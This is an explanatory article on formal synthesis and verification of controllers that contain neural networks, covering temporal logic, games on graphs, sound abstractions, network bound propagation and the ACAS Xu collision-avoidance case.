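# Formal synthesis of controllers that contain learned components

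## Controllers, learned components and games on graphs

A controller is a program or circuit that repeatedly reads measurements of a physical system and picks the next command for it. Examples include a car's cruise control and the software that steers a warehouse robot. Engineers mostly write controllers by hand and test them afterwards. Reactive synthesis automates the writing. An engineer states in a logical language what the system must and must not do, and an algorithm either constructs a controller that meets this specification whatever the environment does, or reports that no such controller exists. Reactive synthesis began in the 1950s as a question in mathematical logic and now has applications in hardware circuits, device drivers and robots.

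Many controllers today contain learned components, usually neural networks, which engineers train on data. Training can produce good behaviour where nobody knows how to write the program, but it does not provide the proof that synthesis does. *SMC-ES* (2026), a paper on synthesising controllers by simulation, states that learning-based methods, especially those that scale to complex systems, generally cannot guarantee how the controller and the plant (the physical system and the disturbances acting on it) will behave together.

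Suppose a robot carries parcels back and forth between the two ends of a hospital floor. A wide hall and a narrow corridor connect the ends. A cleaner pushes a heavy cart around the same floor, and the robot and the cart cannot pass each other in the corridor. The robot must never collide with the cart, and it should keep delivering.

A trained part can sit in several places in such a machine. A network may be the policy itself, choosing the robot's moves, and is then typically trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward). Or conventional logic may choose the moves but rely on an image classifier that labels camera pictures "corridor free" or "corridor occupied". A network may also predict the environment, such as where the cart will be in two seconds or how far the wheels will slip on a wet floor. Finally, learning may only help to find the controller.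 *Learning-Based Synthesis of Safety Controllers* (Neider and Markgraf, 2019) trains decision trees that describe a set of states in which the controller can remain safe, and a separate checker either accepts each proposed set or returns a counterexample to learn from. *Universal Safety Controllers with Learned Prophecies* (2025) likewise runs a model checker on the controller its learning step produces and repeats the learning if the check fails. When a proof covers the finished controller in this way, the quality of the training matters little. In the other arrangements, the network's behaviour still affects how the robot responds when it meets the cart.

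### Church's problem and temporal logic

Alonzo Church posed the synthesis problem in 1957, with digital circuits in mind. In Finkbeiner's formulation, from *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, the environment chooses values for a set I of Boolean input variables and the system chooses values for a set O of Boolean output variables, at every step and forever. A specification is the set of infinite sequences of these values that are acceptable. The task is to find a function f that maps the inputs so far to the current outputs, such that every infinite input sequence, together with the outputs f produces for it, belongs to the specification.

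Synthesis is difficult mostly because the controller must choose each action using only what it has observed so far. For example, a specification might require the robot to brake at a given step exactly when the cart appears at the next step. Many infinite sequences satisfy this requirement, but no controller can guarantee it, because the decision to brake depends on something that has not happened yet. Such a specification is called satisfiable but not realisable. Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues (2011), in *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs*, note that two early attempts at synthesis from temporal logic reduced the problem to satisfiability and so did not treat the environment as an adversary.

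The usual specification language is linear temporal logic (LTL). An LTL formula is true or false at each position of one infinite run of the system. Besides the ordinary connectives it has temporal operators. X φ holds at a position if φ holds at the next one. φ U ψ ("φ until ψ") holds if ψ holds now or at some later position, and φ holds at every position before that. Two abbreviations do most of the work in practice: F φ, "eventually φ", stands for true U φ, and G φ, "always φ", stands for ¬F¬φ. For the robot one might write:

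- G ¬collision: robot and cart never touch.
- G (call → F arrival): after every call the robot arrives sooner or later.
- G F crossing: the robot completes a crossing again and again, without end.

The formula G ¬collision is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. Bloem and colleagues define safety properties through finite prefixes. Any run that violates a safety property has a finite prefix after which no continuation can satisfy it. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and every finite prefix of a run has some continuation that satisfies it. The formulas with F in the list are liveness properties. A finite test can therefore catch a safety violation but can never refute a liveness property, since a robot that has not yet arrived might still arrive. Adding a deadline turns this requirement into a safety property, because any violation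 of "arrive within thirty steps of every call" is certain by the thirty-first step after the call. Some formulas combine safety and liveness. "Stay out of the corridor until the light turns green", written with U, forbids early entry and also requires that the light eventually turn green.

Whatever the engineer leaves out of the formula has no influence on the resulting controller, so the controller can also meet the specification in ways the engineer did not have in mind. Finkbeiner's example is an arbiter, a circuit that shares one resource between two clients. It must never grant the resource to both at once, and every request must eventually lead to a grant. He draws a five-state machine that tracks the requests, then points out a much simpler solution that ignores them and grants the resource to each client in turn forever.

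### The game

McNaughton had the idea of treating Church's problem as a game between the system and its environment, and tried to solve it that way in a 1965 technical report. According to *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023), Landweber found an error in the proof, and McNaughton then let him publish a complete solution, which appeared in a 1969 paper by Büchi and Landweber.

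The game is played on a directed graph with a finite set V of vertices and a set E of edges, in which every vertex has at least one outgoing edge. Each vertex belongs to either the controller or the environment. A token starts on one vertex, and at each step the owner of the current vertex moves it along an outgoing edge. The game never ends, so the token follows an infinite path, called a play. A winning condition specifies which plays the controller wins. In a safety game, the controller wins if the token never visits an unsafe vertex.

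A strategy for the controller is a function that takes the play so far and returns the next edge. It is winning from a vertex v if the controller wins every play that starts at v and follows the strategy. The winning region is the set of vertices from which the controller has a winning strategy. In safety games, the controller needs only a memoryless strategy, which depends only on the current vertex, so it can be a lookup table.

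Martin's theorem (Borel determinacy) implies that when the players take turns and see everything, exactly one side can force a win from each vertex, for every winning condition that arises in synthesis. This can fail when both players move at once, as in rock-paper-scissors, where every fixed choice loses to some reply. Determinacy is useful to engineers when synthesis fails, because the environment then has a winning strategy that shows concretely what goes wrong.

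### A safety game solved by hand

Here is the hospital floor as a game with six vertices. By symmetry the vertex v1 stands for both ends of the floor.

| Vertex | Who moves | Situation | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | controller | robot at one end of the floor | v1 (wait), v2 (take the hall), v3 (take the corridor) |
| v2 | environment | robot in the hall | v1 (cart lets it through), v2 (cart blocks the way) |
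| v3 | environment | robot in the corridor, cart outside | v1 (cart stays out), v4 (cart comes in) |
| v4 | controller | cart approaching in the corridor | v5 (make for a side door), v6 (stop) |
| v5 | environment | robot at the side door, cart close behind | v1 (cart passes), v6 (cart hits the robot) |
| v6 | environment | collision | v6 |

The only unsafe vertex is v6. The method works backwards from B₀ = {v6} to find the vertices from which the environment can force a collision. Each round adds every environment vertex with at least one edge into the current set, since the environment can take that edge, and every controller vertex whose edges all lead into the set, since the controller must take one of them.

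In the first round v5 joins, because the cart can hit the robot from there. The controller vertex v4 does not join yet, because one of its edges leads to v5, which was not in B₀. So B₁ = {v5, v6}. In the second round both edges of v4 lead into the set, so B₂ = {v4, v5, v6}. The third round adds v3, where the cart can enter the corridor. The fourth round adds nothing, so the set is a fixpoint. The vertex v1 has an edge to v3, but the controller owns v1 and need not take that edge. Every edge from v2 leads to v1 or back to v2. The winning region is the set of remaining vertices, {v1, v2}.

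The computation shows that the robot can safely do anything at v1 except enter the corridor. The corridor is unsafe because the graph allows the cart to enter it and then hit the robot at the door. The result may look overcautious because a game solver does not consider how likely those two moves are. Waiting and taking the hall are both safe at v1, so the computation yields more than one strategy, and a shield, a module that restricts a learned policy at run time, would allow the policy either option.

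A careful implementation looks at each edge once. For every controller vertex, it keeps a counter of the outgoing edges that lead into the growing set, and it adds the vertex when the counter reaches the vertex's total number of outgoing edges. Bertrand and colleagues give the running time as O(m), which is linear in the number of edges m (twelve for the hospital floor). The difficulty of synthesis therefore comes less from solving the safety game than from the size of the graphs that realistic problems produce.

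Synthesis often does not require knowing the whole winning region. Neider and Markgraf use what they call a winning set, which is any set of vertices that meets four conditions: it contains all initial vertices, it contains no unsafe vertices, each controller vertex in it has at least one edge that stays in the set, and all edges of each environment vertex in it stay in the set. The controller can play safely forever by staying in such a set, and one can check the conditions vertex by vertex without knowing how the set was found. If a robot starts at v1, {v1} is a winning set because the robot can wait there.

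A robot can win the safety game by waiting at v1 forever, but then it never delivers a parcel. To require deliveries, we can add the condition G F crossing, which says that the token must go from v2 back to v1 (or get through the corridor) infinitely often. Games in which the controller must take certain edges infinitely often are called Büchi games, and they take O(mn) time to solve, where n is the number of vertices. The controller cannot win this one, because the environment can keep the token at v2 forever by blocking the hall and can cause a collision in the corridor. No controller can guarantee deliveries if the cart is free to do anything, so the engineer has to either make an assumption about the cart's behaviour or assign probabilities to it.

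### From a formula to a parity game

The standard way to turn an LTL formula into a game is to translate it first into an automaton, since the formula doesn't mark unsafe vertices as the six-vertex graph did. An automaton on infinite words is a finite machine that reads a run one letter at a time, where each letter is a setting of the inputs and outputs. It accepts or rejects the run according to which states it visits infinitely often. Every LTL formula has an equivalent Büchi automaton, which accepts a run if it visits some accepting state infinitely often.

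This automaton is in general nondeterministic: the same letter can lead from one state to several next states, and the input is accepted if at least one sequence of choices is accepting. *A LTL Fragment for GR(1)-Synthesis* (2011) points out that such automata are in general unusable for synthesis. For example, the formula F G ¬alarm means that from some moment on the alarm stays silent, and its automaton has to jump at exactly that moment. In a game, one of the players would have to make the jump, and would need to know the future to make it correctly. If the controller jumps and the environment then sounds the alarm one last time, the controller loses a play that satisfies the formula.

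The next step is to make the automaton deterministic. McNaughton proved in 1966 that this is always possible with a richer acceptance condition, and in 1988 Safra gave a construction that turns a nondeterministic Büchi automaton with n states into a deterministic automaton with 2^O(n log n) states. Piterman later adapted the construction to produce a parity automaton. Each state of a parity automaton has a whole-number priority, and a run is accepted if the largest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. For example, if completed crossings have priority 2, battery alarms priority 3 and everything else priority 1, the robot wins exactly the plays with infinitely many crossings and only finitely many alarms.

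In Finkbeiner's construction of the game, the controller owns one vertex q for each state of the deterministic automaton. It moves by choosing outputs o, which takes the token to the environment vertex (q, o). The environment then chooses inputs, and the token goes to the state that the automaton reaches from q on these outputs and inputs. The result is a parity game, and a winning strategy in it is a controller for the original formula. Winning strategies in parity games need no memory beyond the current vertex, so the synthesised controller only has to track the automaton's state. The recursive algorithm that Bertrand and colleagues present takes time O(mn^(d−1)) for priorities up to d. Solving parity games is in both NP and coNP, and quasi-polynomial algorithms exist. Whether a polynomial one exists is an open question.

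The bottleneck in LTL synthesis is translating the formula into an automaton. The automaton can be exponentially larger than the formula, and determinising it adds a second exponential. Doubly exponential growth is fast: 2^(2^5) is about four billion, and 2^(2^10) has 309 digits. No algorithm can avoid this in the worst case, because Pnueli and Rosner showed in 1989 that LTL synthesis is complete for doubly exponential time, as *Finite LTL Synthesis is EXPTIME-complete* (2016) recounts. Model checking, which checks an existing system against the formula, needs only a single exponential. LTL was still an improvement on the logic in which Büchi and Landweber solved Church's problem. The complexity of translating that logic into automata exceeds every fixed tower of exponentials, and Larry Stockmeyer wrote in his 1974 thesis that any search for an efficient algorithm was "foredoomed".

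Worst cases are not typical cases, and tools for full LTL exist; the first synthesis competition, in 2014, used a collection of roughly 500 benchmark problems. But much of the practical success came from giving up part of the logic. The best-known fragment is Generalized Reactivity(1), or GR(1). A GR(1) specification has the form

(G F p₁ ∧ … ∧ G F p_m) → (G F q₁ ∧ … ∧ G F q_n),

in which each p is an assumption about the environment and each q a guarantee that the system owes in return. Conditions on the initial states and on single steps, which cover safety, go alongside. For the robot the formula could be "if the cart leaves the hall free infinitely often, then the robot completes infinitely many crossings". This specification is realisable on the six-vertex graph. The controller always takes the hall, and the only way left for the environment to stop it is to block the hall for ever,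 which breaks the assumption.

GR(1) avoids both exponential translations because the user supplies the pieces in deterministic form. Bloem and colleagues solve the game in O(mnN²) symbolic steps, where N is the number of states. Each symbolic step works on whole sets of states, computing all states from which the controller can force the next state into a given set. The algorithm nests three fixpoints. The outermost keeps the states from which the controller can keep meeting the guarantees forever. The middle one builds up the set of states from which the controller can reach the next guarantee. The innermost adds states in which the controller may be stuck, provided that some assumption stays false for as long as it is stuck. Since k Boolean variables give up to 2^k states, the number of steps is singly exponential in the number of variables. *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis*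 (2024) adds that it is polynomial when the number of variables is fixed.

The limits GR(1) places on specifications seem tolerable in most applications. *Spectra* (2019), which describes a specification language built on GR(1), states that the fragment covers most of a well-known catalogue of specification patterns, and lists robotics among its uses. Bloem and colleagues synthesised a bus arbiter from an industrial standard and presented it, with a buffer design from IBM, as the first realistic industrial examples. However, GR(1) cannot express a list of separate requirements of the form "if this recurs for ever, so does that", each with its own condition. *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis* attempts to admit arbitrary LTL liveness while keeping the speed of GR(1) on the parts of a specification that fit the fragment.

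### Chance, and what a guarantee can mean

The other way to model the cart is to assign probabilities to its moves. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the controller chooses the edge at some vertices, and at the rest the edge is drawn from a known probability distribution. If the controller, the environment and chance all have vertices, the model is a stochastic game. Bertrand and colleagues count chance as half a player, which makes the MDP a 1½-player game and the stochastic game a 2½-player game.

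Suppose we observe the hospital floor and find that the cart blocks the robot in the hall with probability 0.9 at each turn. The cart follows the robot into the corridor with probability 0.1, and if the robot then reaches the side door, the cart hits it with probability 0.2. With these probabilities, we can make several different claims about the same six-vertex graph.

The strongest claim holds for every behaviour of the environment. The fixpoint computation established this guarantee for {v1, v2} without using the numbers. A robot that stays in the hall does not collide, whatever the cart does.

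A weaker claim holds, namely that the robot crosses the hall infinitely many times with probability one. A robot in the hall is still stuck after k turns with probability 0.9^k, which is about half a percent for k = 50 and tends to zero as k grows, so it completes each crossing with probability one. The graph still contains the play in which the cart blocks the hall for ever, but that play has probability zero and does not affect the claim. In the game without chance, an adversary could pick that play, which is why the same requirement failed there.

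Often even probability one is too strict a requirement, and the engineer instead requires the probability of success to be at least some threshold. If the controller heads for the side door when the cart comes in, a trip through the corridor ends in a collision with probability 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so one trip meets a threshold of 0.98. A policy that always takes the corridor completes fifty trips without a collision with probability 0.98^50, roughly 0.36, and if it runs forever, it collides with probability one. A safety threshold therefore usually needs a horizon, the number of steps or missions over which it must hold.

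All of this treats the numbers 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 as known, but in practice they are estimated from data that may be unrepresentative by chance. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee accounts for this by bounding the error by some ε with confidence 1 − δ over the random draw of the data. For example, suppose the robot completes 299 independent test crossings without a collision. If its true collision rate were above one percent, the probability of this result would be below 0.99^299, which is just under 0.05. So with 95 percent confidence, the collision rate is at most one percent. The one percent is the risk per crossing, and the remaining five percent is the chance that the test was misleading and the statement about risk is false.

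Sure winning implies winning with probability one, which implies meeting every probability threshold, as long as all three refer to the same graph. PAC statements fall outside this ranking because they concern how well the data support a model or a test result. They also assume that the test crossings come from the same distribution as later ones. If the hospital buys a faster cart, the 299 clean runs were recorded under conditions that no longer hold. The worst-case guarantee depends on the graph being correct. If the modeller had left out the edge from v3 to v4, the solver would have declared the corridor safe, and its proof would have been valid for the incomplete graph.

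### Why a network cannot simply go into the graph

Graph search can check the safety of a trained policy whose inputs are the vertices of a finite graph. One evaluates the network at each controller vertex, deletes the outgoing edges it does not pick, and checks whether the remaining graph contains a path to an unsafe vertex. The hospital floor example requires two evaluations, at v1 and v4. However, networks are mostly used where no such list of vertices exists.

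A greyscale camera image of 100 by 100 pixels with 256 brightness levels has 256^10,000 possible values, a number with more than 24,000 digits. Symbolic methods describe sets of states with formulas instead of listing each state, which makes many large games solvable. But the backward step of the fixpoint computation would then require a formula for all inputs on which the network's output leads into the bad set. Many networks consist of units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. A network with k such units can behave as a different linear function for each pattern of active and inactive units, and there are up to 2^k patterns, so the set of inputs that lead into the bad set can split into that many pieces.

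Real-valued states raise a further problem, even without a network. They make the graph infinite, and the fixpoint computation on an infinite graph may never end, as Neider and Markgraf warn. For example, if gravity pulls a robot without brakes one metre closer to the edge of a slope at every step, the unsafe set grows by one metre per round, and on an unbounded slope it never stops growing. According to *Synthesis of Infinite State Systems* (2025), Church did not explicitly restrict his problem to finite-state systems; the restriction came with the 1969 solution, and comparatively few papers have gone beyond it since. Training a network does not provide the missing guarantee. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) makes this point for stability, the property that a system settles down to a desired state: training uses finitely many samples, but the property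 must hold at every point of a continuous domain.

Perception is harder still, because the graph is hard to define as well as large. The vertices of the game are true situations, such as "cart in the corridor", but the classifier receives pictures. Including the classifier in the graph would require specifying which pictures each situation can produce, and nobody has a formula for all pictures of a corridor with a cart in it. The games above also assume that both players see where the token is, whereas a controller that depends on a classifier receives only the classifier's output, which may be wrong. If the model lets the environment choose that output freely, the environment can choose the wrong output every time, and a controller that needs to know where the cart is will lose from almost every vertex. If the model instead uses a measured error rate of one percent, the result holds only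 if errors are as rare in use as in the test and one error does not make the next more likely. The second condition is doubtful for a camera that takes thirty pictures a second of the same badly lit corridor.

A learned predictor of the cart's movement poses the same dilemma because it outputs a single forecast. If the graph has an edge only for that forecast, it omits other moves the cart may make, and a proof about the graph may not hold for the real cart. Adding an edge to every conceivable position of the cart leaves the winning region empty. Methods that combine synthesis with learned components therefore use other things in place of the network, such as a sound abstraction (a smaller model that includes every behaviour of the original), an interval around each prediction, a table of error probabilities, or a check on the network's output while the system runs.

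## Replacing a neural network by a sound abstraction

A game solver needs a finite graph, but a trained network computes a function on real numbers. One way to connect them is to divide the state space into finitely many cells, usually boxes, and record only the range of outputs the network can produce in each cell. Each cell becomes a vertex of the game, and the edges follow from the recorded ranges.

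Take a robot whose state consists of its position and speed. A synthesised controller gives it commands such as "drive slowly" or "stop", and a trained network turns each command into motor currents. For every cell q and every command u, we first compute an interval that contains the network's output for every state in q. We then put this interval into the equations of motion, together with any bounded disturbance, and get a set that contains every possible next state. We draw an edge from the vertex (q, u) to each cell that overlaps this set. In the game, the controller picks u at q, which moves the token to (q, u), and the environment then picks one of the outgoing edges. A cell counts as unsafe if it contains any unsafe state.

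If the network is the policy itself, no controller choices are left to synthesize. The environment makes every move in the game, so solving the game amounts to verifying the network.

A water tank gives an example small enough to calculate by hand. At each step, a network with a single unit drains ReLU(x − 2) metres, where x is the water level in metres. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so the network drains everything above two metres and nothing below. The next level is x − ReLU(x − 2). Levels below 1.25 metres are unsafe because a pump runs dry. From any level in the cell [2, 3], the next level is exactly 2, so the real tank is safe. Whether the graph shows this depends on how tightly we bound the network's output.

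### Carrying a strategy back to the real system

Solving the game yields a strategy that assigns commands to cells, but the robot is always in some particular state. The natural translation is to find the cell that contains the current state, look up its command and give that command to the robot. Reissig, Weber and Rungger (2015), in *Feedback Refinement Relations for the Synthesis of Symbolic Controllers*, worked out when this is correct. Write F(x, u) for the set of states that the real system can reach from x in one step under the command u, and F̂(q, u) for the set of cells to which the graph has an edge from (q, u). Every state must lie in at least one cell. The cells form a feedback refinement of the real system if two conditions hold for every cell q and every state x in q:

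- every command available at q is also available at x;
- for each such command u, every cell that contains a state of F(x, u) belongs to F̂(q, u).

The second condition is that the graph has an edge for everything the real system can do. Suppose the robot is in a state x in the cell q, and the strategy gives the command u. Wherever the robot ends up, the cell containing its new state is a successor of (q, u) in the graph. The same holds at every later step, so the sequence of cells the robot visits is a play of the game in which the controller follows its winning strategy. The controller wins all such plays. Reissig and colleagues proved this for every specification that concerns single runs, which includes all of LTL. They also proved the converse, that if every controller for the graph carries over in this way, the relation between states and cells must be a feedback refinement.

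If the graph lacks an edge that the real system can take, the argument fails when the system takes it. The robot is then in a cell that the solver did not consider at that point, and the strategy may have no safe command there. Estimating the network's range from a thousand sampled states per cell can miss such an edge if the extreme output lies between the samples. Extra edges for the environment are safe because a strategy that wins against an environment with more moves also wins against one with fewer, so these edges can only shrink the winning region. An extra command for the controller would be as dangerous as a missing edge for the environment, but the first condition rules it out.

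The loss of precision can still be severe, especially for liveness properties. Suppose a robot moves 0.1 metres to the right at every step and the cells are one metre wide. From the cell [0, 1], the possible next positions are [0.1, 1.1]. This interval overlaps [0, 1], so the graph has an edge from the cell to itself. In the abstraction, the environment can take this edge forever and keep the robot from reaching its target, although the real robot leaves the cell within eleven steps.

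*Compositional abstraction and safety synthesis using overlapping symbolic models* (2017) notes that feedback refinement is a stricter version of an older notion, alternating simulation. An alternating simulation requires that for every command at the cell q, there is some command at the real state x after which every possible next state lies in at least one successor cell. The two commands may differ, and the right one at x may depend on where x lies in the cell. Reissig and colleagues give an example in which one cell holds two states, and each of two commands makes progress from only one of them. An alternating simulation exists, but a controller that receives only the cell cannot choose the right command. If cells overlap, the controller may also have to run a copy of the whole abstraction to track its position in the game, and such an abstraction can have millions of states and billions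 of transitions. Under feedback refinement, the controller needs only the current cell and the strategy.

### Bounding the output of a network

Interval bound propagation is the sound method that needs the least computation. Each unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies ReLU. Given an interval for each input, the sum is smallest when inputs with positive weights are at their lower ends and inputs with negative weights are at their upper ends, and largest in the opposite case. Because ReLU never decreases, adding the constant and applying ReLU to these two values bounds the unit's output. Repeating this layer by layer bounds the whole network's output and takes about twice as much computation as evaluating the network.

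For the tank and the cell [2, 3], the input x − 2 lies in [0, 1], so the network drains between 0 and 1 metres. Subtracting [0, 1] from [2, 3] gives [1, 3] for the next level. This interval includes levels below 1.25, so the graph gets an edge to an unsafe cell and the analysis raises a false alarm. Interval arithmetic ignores how the drain depends on the level, so it combines a level of 2 with a drain of 1 to get the value 1, even though the network drains one metre only when the level is 3.

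Linear relaxation preserves much of this connection by bounding each unit with linear functions of the input instead of fixed numbers. On [2, 3] the input to ReLU is never negative, so the drain is exactly x − 2 and the next level is x − (x − 2) = 2.

The harder case is a unit whose input z ranges over an interval [l, u] with l < 0 < u, so that ReLU has a kink inside the interval. The line u(z − l)/(u − l) bounds ReLU from above, and any line αz with α between 0 and 1 bounds it from below. On the cell [1.5, 3], the input z = x − 2 lies in [−0.5, 1]. The upper line gives a drain of at most (2/3)(x − 1.5), so the next level is at least x/3 + 1, which is at least 1.5. The lower line with α = 1 gives a drain of at least x − 2, so the next level is at most 2. The resulting interval [1.5, 2] is exact, whereas interval arithmetic alone gives [0.5, 3]. The choice of slope matters because α = 0 would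 have given an upper bound of 3, and current tools search for good slopes by gradient ascent.

In a deep network, the errors from relaxing individual units add up. Verifiers then use branch-and-bound. They pick a unit whose activation function has a kink, treat positive and negative inputs to it as separate cases, and compute new bounds for each case. For ReLU networks this eventually gives a definite answer, but the number of cases can double with every unit they split.

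The analysis can also lose the connection between state and output after the network, in the equations of motion. If a verifier returns only the interval [0, 1] for the drain, subtracting it from [2, 3] produces the false alarm again, however good the verifier is. Some closed-loop analysis tools therefore insert the linear bounds, rather than the interval, into the plant model.

### Splitting cells

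Splitting [2, 3] into two smaller cells also removes the alarm. On [2, 2.5] the network drains between 0 and 0.5, so interval arithmetic gives [1.5, 2.5] for the next level. On [2.5, 3] it drains between 0.5 and 1, which gives the same interval. This interval lies entirely above 1.25. On the remaining safe cell, [1.25, 2), the network drains nothing and the level does not change. The graph now has no edge from a safe cell to an unsafe one, which proves that a tank filled to between 1.25 and 3 metres does not run dry over any number of steps. In general, a cell of width w inside [2, 3] gives the interval [2 − w, 2 + w].

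Counterexample-guided refinement automatically chooses which cells to split. It solves the game on a coarse graph and stops if the controller wins. Otherwise, it takes a path by which the environment reaches an unsafe cell and checks whether the real system can follow it. If a fixed policy reaches an unsafe state in the real system, a finer graph will not help. If no real state can follow the path beyond some cell, the edge there exists only because the bounds are coarse, so the method splits that cell and solves the game again. If the controller still has choices, the environment's winning strategy branches on each choice, and the check must follow the branches.

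Refinement does not always terminate. If we declared all tank levels below 2 unsafe, the real level would never become unsafe from [2, 3], but interval arithmetic would raise a false alarm for every width w, because its lower bound, 2 − w, is always less than 2.

The main obstacle is the number of cells. Halving a box along each of d axes produces 2^d boxes. A grid with 100 intervals per axis has ten thousand cells in two dimensions and a trillion in six. Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2023) write in *Neural Abstraction-Based Controller Synthesis and Deployment* that the list of transitions can grow with the square of the number of cells and quickly exceeds a computer's working memory. Refining only where alarms occur delays this growth, but it remains exponential in the number of dimensions.

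### What current verifiers can handle

The annual competition VNN-COMP compares tools that check properties of a single network evaluation, such as "for every input in this box, the output stays below 5". In the 2025 round, seven tools ran on 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation on graphics processors with branch-and-bound. It settled 2,575 problems in the main track, 1,493 with a proof and 1,082 with a counterexample.

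The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million, in the image classifier VGG16. Network size is little guide to which cells a game could use, because the large networks are paired with tiny input regions. Some VGG16 problems alter a single pixel. In the MetaRoom set, which is about indoor robots, the robot's camera moves by about a hundredth of a millimetre. At two hundredths of a millimetre per cell, a ten-metre corridor would need half a million cells along its length alone. The cersyve set is the closest to a game abstraction. It consists of nine control tasks in which a property must hold throughout a bounded state space. Its networks have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and its states have two to six dimensions.

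The verifiers can also be wrong. Kaulen and colleagues recorded five incorrect or unsupported answers from the runner-up NeuralSAT, two from another tool, CORA, and 55 from SobolBox, which relies on sampling and offers no proof. They also found counterexamples that violated a property on one computer but satisfied it on another because of floating-point rounding. When they allowed a tolerance of one millionth, the number of answers they counted as incorrect rose to 17 for NeuralSAT and 20 for CORA. A bound for exact real numbers therefore may not hold on the machine that runs the network, and some tools widen their intervals to allow for rounding. In the longer term, the organisers want verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

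Closed-loop analysis follows the network and the plant as they act on each other over many steps. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four tools for this on twelve benchmarks. In one benchmark, a network with five layers of 20 neurons controls a car behind another car that suddenly brakes. The tools check whether a collision can occur within five seconds when the car's initial speed varies by only 0.2. In another, a network of 500 neurons steers a simple vehicle for ten seconds from a range of starting positions 0.05 wide along each axis.

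The durations are short because the usual tools carry a set of states forward step by step, and the excess from one step becomes part of the starting set for the next. Mitsch, in *Towards Verification-Driven Control Learning*, judges that this limits guarantees in practice to seconds at most, which is too short for a flight of several hours. A game on cells doesn't have this limit, because its fixpoint covers infinite plays, but it requires covering the whole region of interest with cells. Mitsch sketches an alternative without a grid. A control envelope specifies by formulas which outputs are acceptable in which region of the state space. A theorem prover shows that any controller within the envelope remains safe forever, and a network verifier then shows that the network stays within it. The difficulty is then to find an envelope that is wide enough for the network and narrow enough for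 the proof.

### Sets, probability intervals and fitted models

The abstraction so far replaces the network with a set of possible outputs and lets the environment choose any of them. This supports the strongest guarantee, which is that the real system meets its specification in every run if the controller wins the game and the plant model and bounds are correct. As in any game without chance, the analysis does not depend on how rare an outcome is, so a cell with one state that leads to a collision is as bad as a cell where every state does.

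Intervals of probabilities are a less strict abstraction. On the hospital floor, the cart entered the corridor with a probability of exactly 0.1. Suppose we know only that, for a given forecast by a learned predictor, this probability lies between 0.05 and 0.15. In the resulting model, an interval MDP, the environment chooses any probability in the interval, and the outcome is then drawn with that probability. Such a model can be used to guarantee a minimum probability of success. With the same risk at the side door as before, a trip through the corridor is safe with probability at least 0.97 instead of 0.98. If the interval comes from data, this bound is only as certain as the interval.

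The interval has to contain the cart's actual future position, but bound propagation can show only that the predictor's output always lies between two and four metres. When a network acts on the robot, for example by setting motor currents, a bound on its output also bounds what the robot receives. For a network that makes predictions, we also need a bound on the prediction error.

A small average error in a fitted model is not enough to guarantee anything about the real system. The error can average 0.01 metres and still be one metre in one percent of the states. The average is also taken over the states in the test data, and a controller optimised on the fitted model may visit others. If the model is too optimistic about some region, the solver will tend to produce a controller that steers the system there. Latent models (small MDPs learned together with a map from the real states) and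 confusion matrices (tables of how often a classifier mistakes one label for another) likewise need an error bound before they can support a guarantee.

Majumdar and colleagues show how to make a fitted model sound when every case can be checked. They start from a finite abstraction that is too large for working memory and train a network to reproduce its transitions. They then compare the network with the original on every pair of cell and command, and widen its predicted sets by the resulting error. The widened sets contain every original transition, so a strategy computed with them is correct. This reduced the memory needed for synthesis by an average factor of 131,000 on their benchmarks. They also compressed the finished strategy into a second network, with a small table of exceptions for the cells where its answer is wrong. The method works because the network has a finite table to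 match, and nobody has such a table for camera images.

In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) abstracted a network that finds the lane markings for a self-driving vehicle. They fitted a piecewise linear function to the network's estimates and put a set of allowed errors around it. They made each set as large as the vehicle's safety permitted, so the vehicle is provably safe with any perception system whose estimates stay inside the sets. They only measured how often the actual network's estimates do so. For some road and lighting conditions, more than 90 percent were inside the sets, but the match was much worse in parts of the state space. Neither the proof nor the measurements establish what happens when an estimate falls outside.

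### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its advisories are a weak or strong turn to either side and "clear of conflict". Its designers modelled encounters as an MDP and used dynamic programming to compute a score for each advisory in each situation. The resulting table took up hundreds of gigabytes, according to Majumdar and colleagues, and researchers compressed it about a thousandfold into 45 neural networks of 300 neurons each. The previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude determine which network runs. Its five inputs are the distance and direction to the other aircraft, that aircraft's relative heading, and the two speeds. The compression does not guarantee that a network gives the same advisory as the table.

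The networks became a standard test for verifiers. At first, checking a single property took between seconds and days, and some checks did not finish; the 2025 competition allowed 116 seconds for each check. But each property concerns only one evaluation of a network, for example that the network commands a turn if another aircraft comes from straight ahead. Whether the aircraft collide depends on a long series of advisories and on how the aircraft move between advisories.

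Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, analysed the closed loop without bound propagation. They rounded the state to a grid before the network reads it, so all states in a grid cell produce the same advisory and one evaluation per cell is enough, whatever the size of the network. They assumed perfect sensors, an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, and an aircraft that follows each advisory at once, all of which favour the system. They also checked for collisions only once a second.

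The search ran backwards from the unsafe states, in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart. Bak and Tran divided these states into 1,267,200 pieces. For each piece, they calculated exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier under a given advisory. They then ran the networks on all grid cells that overlap this set of earlier states and kept the cells where a network issues that advisory. They repeated this step until no cells remained, which proves the piece unreachable, or until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, the distance at which an encounter begins.

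Within a minute, this search found collisions in the system with rounding, and the same encounters also ended in collisions when Bak and Tran replayed them without rounding. In one encounter, the aircraft was already moving clear of a faster one behind it when the advisories turned it back into the faster aircraft's path. Because the assumptions were so favourable, the collisions are strong evidence against these networks. This evidence applies to the neural compression of an early prototype, not to the original table.

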